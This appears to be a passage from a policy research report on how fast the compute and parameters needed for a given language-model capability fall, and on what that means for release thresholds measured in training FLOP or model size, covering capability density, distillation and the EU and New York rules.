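As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and scored higher when it reasoned before answering. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, equivalent to about 47× a year. However, the newer model generated about 60 million tokens on the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one.

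Each of Scher's lines passes through only two to eight models, and some of the slopes are implausibly steep. At an index score of 45, the line implies that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model to reach that score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less compute. The slope reflects Anthropic's greater efficiency compared with xAI, not progress made during that week. Anson Ho describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that would be a 244-million-fold gain.

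Errors in the compute data can also bias the method. Because it selects the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, a single figure that is much too low can set the trend, and figures that are much too high usually drop out. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200× a year until he corrected a few faulty entries.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought that a method whose results ranged from 1.15× to over 19,000× could not be reliable. Scher replied that he had little confidence in any particular number, but that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he used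 to believe. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress.

Scher, who also took the other literature into account, forecast a 20× fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He made the forecast testable by using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the baseline, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He predicted that some model would reach 65 by 29 September 2026 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of about 13×, with a narrower interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Scher and Shah had disagreed sharply about the method but expected almost the same result, although Shah thought this measure would overstate true progress. Scher also expected the index to change its tests, so a fair check has to score newer models on the 2025 version.

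### Why the estimates differ

Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. Other researchers want to know how far improved methods push the frontier forward. This is harder to observe because measuring it directly would have required training a very large model with the methods of 2012, and nobody did. Catch-up can be faster because later developers can distil the first successful model and know the goal is achievable. Similarly, Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, while better techniques matter much more for small models that reach an older level of capability.

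The catch-up rate is usually the relevant one for a release threshold. A regulator who has seen a capability in a larger model and sets a cutoff to keep it out of openly released models needs to know how soon a model below the cutoff will have it too. If the regulator is worried about a capability that no model has yet, the catch-up rate applies only after some model reaches it.

Post-training accounts for another part of the gap. The 3× estimate leaves it out. Scher's scores include its benefits, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute it used, which he believes is under 10% of pre-training compute for the great majority of his models. Grok 4 is an exception. His rate therefore fits a threshold that counts only pre-training reasonably well, but it is somewhat too high for one that counts all training compute, especially as developers spend more on reasoning. There is little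 evidence on how fast post-training itself improves. Anthropic has published an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. If that were right and multiplied with the 3× pre-training gain, the total would be about 9× a year.

Shah also pointed out that later models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training, and that their developers are more likely to have tuned them for the tests. Scher accepted both as limitations. His index has a related bias, because it includes many recent tests of using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. This makes older models look weaker than they were at the tasks of their day and inflates the apparent gain. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics in particular. When they repeated their analysis on a set of competition mathematics problems, shared progress rose from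 7.5× to 11×, and the spread between efficient and inefficient models rose from 41× to 186×.

Shah's remaining objection concerns reasoning models, which need less training compute because they use more compute on each answer. He argued that this makes training compute a poor measure of what a capability costs. Scher replied that the cost per task is usually small for anyone planning serious harm, and cited a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah thought that running costs do matter for the tasks people currently pay for. Either way, a cutoff in training FLOP ignores inference compute, so Scher was right to include the gains from reasoning models when judging such a cutoff.

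### Estimates from 2026

In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training. He treats it as tentative and says it could easily change. He also notes that the figure looks strange over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient, though their architectures are not very different. He suspects that better data, and methods that help more at large scale, explain much of the difference.

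*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three lower figures: the 8-month halving time from the 2024 study, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3× a year. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks because the last figure comes from the falling price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, rather than from training compute.

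The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower still, at about 2.5× a year with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. It pools four sources. Tadepalli wants to know how much research a fixed stock of chips could do if AI systems did the work, so he gives half the weight to the price-based estimate. He splits the other half equally between the 2024 study, a study of image recognition, and an estimate of 9% a year that counts only the language-model gains that do not depend on scale. None of these three covers the post-training of recent language models. The pooled figure is a good reason not to dismiss low rates, but it does not update the rate for training compute. For training, Tadepalli cites a separate estimate by Whitfill and two co-authors of about 3.6× a year, with an interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

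Other papers from mid-2026 mostly take their rates from the same literature. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, gives about 6× for modern models and advises readers to check for newer figures.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
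| Ho and colleagues | Most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5×, converted from 7.5× in total | none given |
| Scher | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× median, 57× weighted | 2–200× around his forecast of 20× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training compute, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli | Pooled, half from the price of running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

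For setting a release threshold, the most reasonable central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, with a reasonable range of 2× to 50×. The 3× estimate is too low as a central figure because it omits post-training and because a threshold has to hold against the most efficient developers, not the average one. Scher's 60× depends too much on a few unusual models, although the 8,000-fold fall on MMLU-Pro shows that a rate close to 60× is possible at modest levels of capability. The 9× for the most efficient models, the 13× implied by Shah's forecast and Scher's median of 16× are all fairly close to 10×. The low end of the range allows for the kind of selection bias Whitfill describes and for developers tuning models to the tests.

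If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, it takes about 3.3 years to fall tenfold. At 10× a year it takes one year, and at 50× about seven months. Most of the fast estimates come from two or three years of data, so the upper half of the range is a poor guide to the trend over a decade.

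## Do ever smaller models match the general capability of older large ones?

On most tests of reasoning and mathematics, small models now match much larger models from a year or two earlier, though open models in general do better on published tests than on private ones. Small models have not caught up on obscure facts, where scores still depend on the number of parameters. A fixed size limit would therefore allow the release of models that reason better every year, while their knowledge would grow slowly if at all.

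The yearly gains in the previous section concern training compute. Model size needs a separate measurement, because a developer can use more compute without adding parameters by training the model on more data.

### Capability density

Capability density compares a model's actual size with the size that a standard model would need to do equally well. The team at Tsinghua University in Beijing that introduced the measure calculates it in four steps:

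1. The team trains a series of small reference models on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's loss on the test questions from its parameters and training tokens.
2. A second curve converts loss into a test score. The team fits it to other, better-trained models and to saved copies from partway through their training. The curve is S-shaped, so scores barely move at first, climb quickly as loss falls, and then level off.
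3. For the model under study, the team starts from its test score and reads both curves backwards, which gives the number of parameters a reference model would need for that score. This is the model's effective size.
4. The team divides effective size by actual size.

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

The reference models have a density of 1 by definition. MiniCPM-3, a 4-billion-parameter model that the team helped develop, has a density of about 3, so it performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion parameters. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, have densities below 0.1.

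The highest density among 51 open models doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, Tsinghua University's account of the team's paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. That is an 11-fold gain each year and about 170-fold over the whole period. An earlier version of the analysis, with 29 models, gave a similar doubling time of 3.3 months.

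The trend follows record-setting models, so the typical model may improve more slowly. It also rests on a small set of well-known tests, whose questions can leak into training data and inflate the scores of newer models. On the other hand, the team measured only base models, which have been through pre-training alone. The trend therefore excludes further gains from the later stages that teach models to follow instructions or reason at length.

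Much of the rise in density comes from data. Meta trained its first Llama models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, with more careful cleaning. By the training compute formula, training a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 11 times as much compute. That increase counts toward a cutoff in FLOP but not toward one in parameters. The 11-fold yearly gain in density is close to the 10-fold yearly fall in training compute from the previous section, but they measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

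Shrinking a large model does not by itself raise its density. The Tsinghua team looked at several models made by cutting down or distilling a larger one, and only Gemma 2 9B, which Google distilled from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, was denser than its original. The team suspects that the others had too little training after compression.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open models that run on a single gaming graphics card. With parameters stored in about four bits each (0.54 bytes on average), an Nvidia RTX 4090 can hold about 28 billion of them, and the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, can hold about 40 billion.

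Epoch AI drew a trend line through the best scores in each group and measured the average distance between the lines. The small models trailed by 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, and by 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag was longest, at 12.4 months, on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models.

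These lags are slightly shorter than they would be under a fixed size cutoff. The limit rose from 28 to 40 billion parameters when the newer card came out, so some of the progress came from a larger card. Epoch AI also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in ordinary use longer.

Google's Gemma 2 27B, for example, was released a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and has about 1/67 as many parameters, based on Epoch AI's figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Gemma still scores higher on GPQA Diamond, at 36% to GPT-4's 31%, and on LMArena, where it is rated 1,286 to GPT-4's 1,275.

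The two models are roughly tied on both measures, which is remarkable given their sizes, but these results don't show that Gemma is better. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing gives 25%. A five-point difference is about ten questions, which could easily be luck. An 11-point lead on LMArena means that voters would prefer Gemma about 52% of the time.

Later small models clearly outperformed GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, from April 2025, scores 62% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and 1,328 on LMArena. Its GPQA Diamond score is double GPT-4's, with about a twenty-sixth of the training compute, based on figures from Scher and from Pistillo and colleagues.

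Gains of this kind continued into 2026. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro over 24 months, during which the top score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. One model it lists, Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, has 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them per token. It scores 31 and takes up 14 GB at four bits per parameter. That is about a quarter of the size of the older GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model from 2025, which scores 23 and takes up 57 GB at the same precision, corresponding to about 105 billion parameters.

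The formula gives a rough estimate of training compute, which can't be determined from file size. If Google trained Gemma 4 26B A4B on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-8B, training would have taken 6 × 4 billion × 36 trillion, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. The model would then fall below a release cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Longer reasoning in place of more parameters

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token it writes requires another pass through its active parameters, at about two operations per parameter:

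compute per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written

A model with 32 billion parameters uses 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 10,000 tokens, the same number that a model with 640 billion parameters uses to write 500. The longer answer lets the small model break the problem into parts, try a second method and correct its mistakes, without any change to its weights.

Epoch AI's data include models of the same size with and without this ability. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scores 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 70% on MMLU-Pro. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version that it had trained further on the output of R1, its much larger reasoning model. This version has the same number of parameters and scores 62% and 74%. The gain comes partly from what the small model learned from R1 and partly from the extra tokens it writes,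 but these figures don't show how much each contributed.

Long reasoning also takes up memory, because a model stores intermediate results for every token so far while it writes. Epoch AI estimates that these results occupy 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens and about 15 GiB for 20,000, an average length for a reasoning model's answer in 2025. On an RTX 5090, the longer answers would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters at four bits each, down from 40 billion.

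The price of running models offers a check on the density figure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. It then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, that price fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

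Part of that decline reflects competition between sellers and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell at close to cost. They then divided the price decline for these models by the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic gain of about 3× a year. The rate of decline varied with the level of performance. Before these adjustments, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

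A gain of 3× a year is much smaller than the 11× gain in capability density. Longer answers could account for the difference, because a model with an eleventh of the parameters that writes three and a half times as many tokens costs about a third as much to run. The two studies also cover different periods and tests, so this is only one possible explanation. It suggests that longer answers offset some of the saving from using a smaller model.

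### Stable scores at fixed compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against steady improvement below a cutoff. The researchers collected thousands of open models' scores on six benchmarks and the pre-training compute of each model's base model. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that 98% of the models fall below, to estimate the best score a developer can expect from a given amount of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

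If algorithms were improving quickly, newer models should rise above a curve fitted to older ones. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, about as many models stayed below the curve as expected. They then tested 2,400 more models from April 2024 to March 2026, including the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, and most of these also stayed below the old curves. The main exception was MATH Level 5, where the gains were mainly among models trained with a lot of compute.

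Taken at face value, this contradicts the argument's second premise for most of the tests. It is also hard to reconcile with other scores for the same models. Epoch AI lists gpt-oss-20b, which took only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, at 74% on MMLU-Pro, but the curve gives 56% for three times as much compute.

The most likely explanation is a difference in testing. Zhang and colleagues used the procedure of an established leaderboard, which probably gives models less room to reason before they answer a multiple-choice question. Most of Epoch AI's scores for small models come from Artificial Analysis, which tests reasoning models with reasoning turned on. If this explanation is right, the flat curves show what models can do without long reasoning, and reasoning accounts for much of the recent gain at fixed compute. Anyone who downloads a model can let it reason, so the higher scores are more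 relevant to a release cutoff.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best attainable score at a fixed size of 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Larger models still kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, which requires more knowledge.

On MMLU-Pro, the best score at a fixed model size more than tripled, while the best score at a fixed amount of training compute barely changed. More training data would produce this pattern, because it improves a model of a given size but also increases the compute used to train it. A release threshold set in parameters would then lose its effect faster than one set in FLOP.

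### Do equal scores mean equal generality?

Two models can match on one test and differ widely on another. Epoch AI's data contain several such cases:

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1.8 trillion, unconfirmed | 31% | – | 1,275 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) | 33 billion | 56% | 65% | 1,169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | undisclosed | 60% | 77% | 1,367 |
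| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 27 billion | 43% | 67% | 1,363 |

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, does far better than GPT-4 on science questions, yet voters on LMArena would choose GPT-4's answers about 65% of the time. Gemma 3 27B matches Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the LMArena votes but falls 17 points short on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. Relying on only one of these measures would make one of the small models seem equal to a large model that beats it on the other.

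Some of this unevenness is temporary. Alibaba released the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025 with the same number of parameters. It reached 1,336 on LMArena, well above GPT-4, and kept its score on the science questions.

Private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, test generality better because developers can't train on the questions. A 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks sets score levels on each, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The best open models in 2026 trail closed ones by 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

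Developers of open models may tune them to public tests or fail to remove test questions from their training data, and either would produce this difference. Private benchmarks may also underrate open models, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host these models, to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which could make closed models look better than they are. Both would exaggerate the gap between open and closed models on private tests, so the true difference between public and private tests may be less than four months.

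Zhang and colleagues looked for tuning in a different way and found no clear sign of it. They used scores on an older set of mathematics problems to predict scores on AIME 2025, then checked whether models released after that competition did better than predicted. Those models did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. This method detects leaks of a particular test but would miss heavy training on competition mathematics in general, which would raise both scores.

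Most of the evidence on long tasks and unfamiliar problems concerns large open models. In November 2025, METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tested a version of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. The model completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person 58 minutes, but reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about nine months earlier.

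ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that each require the solver to work out a new rule. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran it in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 46%, against 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. Models small enough to run on a gaming card probably do worse on both kinds of task, since Epoch AI suspects them of the most tuning, but neither result measures how much worse.

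### What small models can't store

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to have stored the year in which a minor university opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of recall with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest ask for details such as the founding year of a little-known institution, or a rarely cited computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

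Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size predicted recall accuracy well, but release date did not. At a given size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. If recall had improved as fast as capability density, it would have risen by 1.29 points a month, or about 31 points over two years.

The paper has serious weaknesses. Li later acknowledged that he had produced it with AI agents in about four days, without outside review, and had published it too early. Two researchers reran the analysis in a 2026 post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that the scoring rule inflated small models' scores. After they corrected for both, the paper's size estimates for closed models fell, from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion for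 the largest.

The trend over time stayed flat in every check they made, including separate adjustments for each developer and each model family. They add that the Tsinghua team never meant its law to cover rare facts, so Li's result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

Limits on how much a model can memorise give a theoretical reason to expect the flat trend. Li cites two estimates of this limit, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, a model with 27 billion parameters can hold between 7 and 12 GB of information, and one with 1.8 trillion can hold between 450 and 810 GB. A founding year takes about 9 bits to store if it could be any of the last 500 years, and no algorithm can store arbitrary dates in less. Better methods for reasoning could still free some parameters to hold facts.

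Capacity is lower in practice, because a fact has to appear many times in training before a model memorises it, and the model needs parameters for other things. Li also cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. In the same work, capacity grew in proportion to size, so a 27-billion-parameter model could memorise about 3% of the database.

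This is the clearest exception to the argument's third premise, that the general capability of models below a fixed cutoff rises over time, and it fits gpt-oss-20b's poor score on short factual questions. The exception is less useful to a regulator than it sounds, for two reasons.

Users can let an open model look up rare facts it didn't memorise, although this probably works less well when the user doesn't know what to search for or when a problem requires many scattered facts at once.

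The limit also applies only to the total amount a model can know, so the developer can choose the subjects. Even 7 GB is equivalent to the text of thousands of textbooks. A developer could fill a small model with chemistry or computer security and leave out sports results and minor universities. A size cutoff therefore restricts the breadth of a model's knowledge much more than its depth in one dangerous field.

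### Total and active parameters

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean all its parameters or only those it uses for each token. DeepSeekMoE has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active, and performs about as well as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Its density relative to that model is about 0.4 counting all parameters and 2.8 counting only active ones. A limit of 10 billion parameters would block DeepSeekMoE only if it applied to total parameters.

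Total parameters determine how much memory a user needs, because any of them may be needed for the next token. They also predict factual recall better than active parameters do. Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in recall, and active parameters explain 41%. Active parameters determine the compute per token, both in training and in use.

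A cutoff in training FLOP therefore puts almost no limit on stored knowledge. For example, Trinity Large and Qwen3-8B took similar amounts of compute to train, but at 2 bits per parameter, Trinity Large can store about 100 GB of information and Qwen3-8B about 2 GB. A developer close to a FLOP cutoff can add experts so that a model stores more facts without using more compute per token. The training data must repeat those facts often enough, and users need enough memory to run the model.

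## Would the gains continue if large training runs were restricted?

Efficiency gains would probably continue, but more slowly. Past gains came while training compute for frontier models was growing about 5× a year, and some depended on that growth, because certain algorithms help only at large scale and small models can learn from large ones. How much a tiered scheme would slow the gains depends on what it restricts. If it limits only release, companies can still train large models and use them to improve small ones. Limits on training would leave small models without ever stronger models to learn from, though most research on efficiency could continue.

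### Algorithms that pay off at scale

The 2024 study behind the 3× estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions that could account for that gain.

The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher removes one component of a model and measures how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gives a modern Transformer 21.7 times the efficiency of an LSTM, the design it replaced, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold. Adding other studies' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, which is nearly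 300 times too small to account for the estimated overall gain.

These experiments used tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each design:

loss = 1.9 + A ÷ C^α

The loss is modeled as 1.9 + A·C^(−α), where C is training compute, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove, and A is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM trained with compute C therefore matches a Transformer trained with an amount proportional to C^(0.067 ÷ 0.093), or C^0.72. The Transformer's advantage, measured as the ratio of the two amounts, grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

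In the paper's revised version, the measured advantage is 7.9-fold at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29-fold at about 3 × 10¹⁶, slightly higher than in the first version. By contrast, a Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so those improvements help about equally at any scale.

The other change that helps more at larger scale is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under influential advice from 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. Research in 2022 on a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Following the older advice wastes little compute in small training runs but more in large ones.

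Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical notable models in 2023, and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the new division of compute for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

The extrapolation is fragile. Epoch AI notes that the original experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the first version extended its curves to 10²³, where it found a gain of over 20,000-fold. In the revised version, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% puts the 2023 total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. According to a forum comment on the first version (*I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*), the experiments measure loss on a body of text, which may miss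 much of what better data does for performance on useful tasks.

### What scale dependence means for a fixed cutoff

A fixed cutoff holds compute at one level. A developer working at that level gets the Transformer's advantage once, when it switches from the LSTM, and the advantage then stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how misleading a long-run average can be with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, so its yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

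*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, applies this to limits on training. It uses the first version's figures, which imply a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 (about 3.5× a year) if compute grows as it did, but only a 155-fold gain (about 1.9× a year) if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM, which developers can't do again. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than the usual estimate of 3× a year suggests.

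By the same reasoning, a release cutoff may hold for longer than average rates suggest, especially if it is low. But 10¹⁸ FLOP is 100,000 times less than even the EU's lower threshold of 10²³. Methods that do nothing at 10¹⁸ may work well at 10²³ or 10²⁴, and no one has run this experiment at that scale.

Forethought also thinks the paper may understate how much the gains depend on scale. The paper treats the gain from mixtures of experts as twofold at every scale, but other studies estimate 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰, and within each study the gain grows with compute. The evidence is only suggestive, but the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models also seems to work poorly in very small models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes.

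### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured progress at fixed compute more directly. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest dataset as with the oldest, but only 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest.

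When Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose by 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That rate is well below the best central estimate for all training, 10× a year, and it fits the nearly flat scores that Zhang and colleagues found at fixed compute. However, Patel and Han left out post-training, distillation and data written by other models, so their figure is better read as what public pre-training methods alone achieved at small scale.

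They suspect that these data gains matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of it and still learn from the rest. Similarly, Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but did harm at high compute. If this is right, better data favours models below a cutoff, unlike the Transformer, which favoured large ones. Developers can also improve data without training a large model, although they will eventually run out of better web text to select. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl.

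Beren Millidge argues more broadly in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains come from better data. According to Epoch AI's summary of his evidence, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay heavily for this data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue. Anson Ho suspects that both data and scale matter, but notes that models improved considerably over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. This is the best sign that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs, but it comes from a period when developers could already learn from existing large models.

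### Why small models improved so much

Mertens and colleagues found the biggest savings in compute among models well below the frontier, which is surprising if algorithms help large training runs most.

The two findings are compatible because they cover different periods and kinds of progress. Gundlach and colleagues compare modern models with the LSTMs of 2012 and exclude post-training. Developers had already switched to Transformers by late 2022, when Mertens and colleagues' data begin. Later improvements in data, fine-tuning and the use of teacher models could therefore help small models most. Mertens and colleagues also suggest that developers can experiment more easily at small scale. They found that developers of smaller models tended to use compute more efficiently, but the difference was not statistically significant.

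The measured gains also depend partly on how compute is counted. The 50-fold fall in compute among major developers runs from Google's Flan UL2, at about 10²³·¹ FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 10²¹·⁴. By the training compute formula, the Nvidia model was trained on only about 100 billion tokens. That was enough because Nvidia made the model by cutting down a larger one and distilling from the original. The count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which was probably more than Flan UL2's.

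At least some of the fastest progress below the frontier depended on larger models, but it still matters for a release cutoff. If a rule counts only the compute used to train the final model, Minitron 4B is a 10²¹·⁴ FLOP model, and anyone may publish it under a cutoff far lower than its parent would need.

### Learning from a larger model

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the one token that actually comes next in a text. In the classic form of distillation, a larger "teacher" supplies a probability for every possible next token, so the smaller "student" learns more from each example. A developer without access to those probabilities can train the student on text the teacher wrote, such as worked solutions to math problems. This text is one kind of synthetic data.

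DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. This saving of more than 30-fold excludes the compute used to train BERT, which served as the teacher. In January 2025, DeepSeek used R1's output to retrain Qwen2.5 32B. Anson Ho thinks OpenAI may have distilled part of its o3 model from the larger GPT-4.5, so the method may also matter near the frontier.

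Under a cap on training, developers could still distill small models from existing large ones, including open models that people have downloaded. Progress from distillation would slow as the small models approached the larger models' level.

However, developers don't always need a stronger model to produce synthetic data. In mathematics and programming, software can check many answers automatically, so even under a cap on training large models, a developer could have a model attempt thousands of problems and train it on the attempts that succeed.

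### Does the teacher's compute count?

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens written by a teacher. The teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token and took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The student's total depends on what the rule counts:

| Compute counted | Student's total |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Its training and the generation of the data | about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
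| Both of these and the teacher's training | about 10²⁶ FLOP |

With a cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer could publish the student under either of the first two methods but not under the third.

The usual method counts only the compute used to train the student model. The EU's guidelines also count the compute used to generate synthetic data. For distilled models, they include the compute used to create the original model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the legal site Technology's Legal Edge. A smaller version of a general-purpose model therefore remains a general-purpose model, however little compute the distillation took.

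New York's RAISE Act, in the form the legislature passed in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute. It did not count the teacher's compute or the generation of data. New York later amended the act, so this wording may not have survived. A cost condition like this would miss many small student models, because they are cheap to make.

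A release cutoff that counted the teacher model's training compute would stop developers from using distillation to get under it, but it would be harder to enforce than a plain compute limit. A cloud provider's records of a customer's compute use don't show where the training data came from. A developer that bought text generated by another company's model may not know how much compute went into training that model. The rule would also have to distinguish deliberate distillation from training on web pages that happen to include AI-written text.

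### Compute for research

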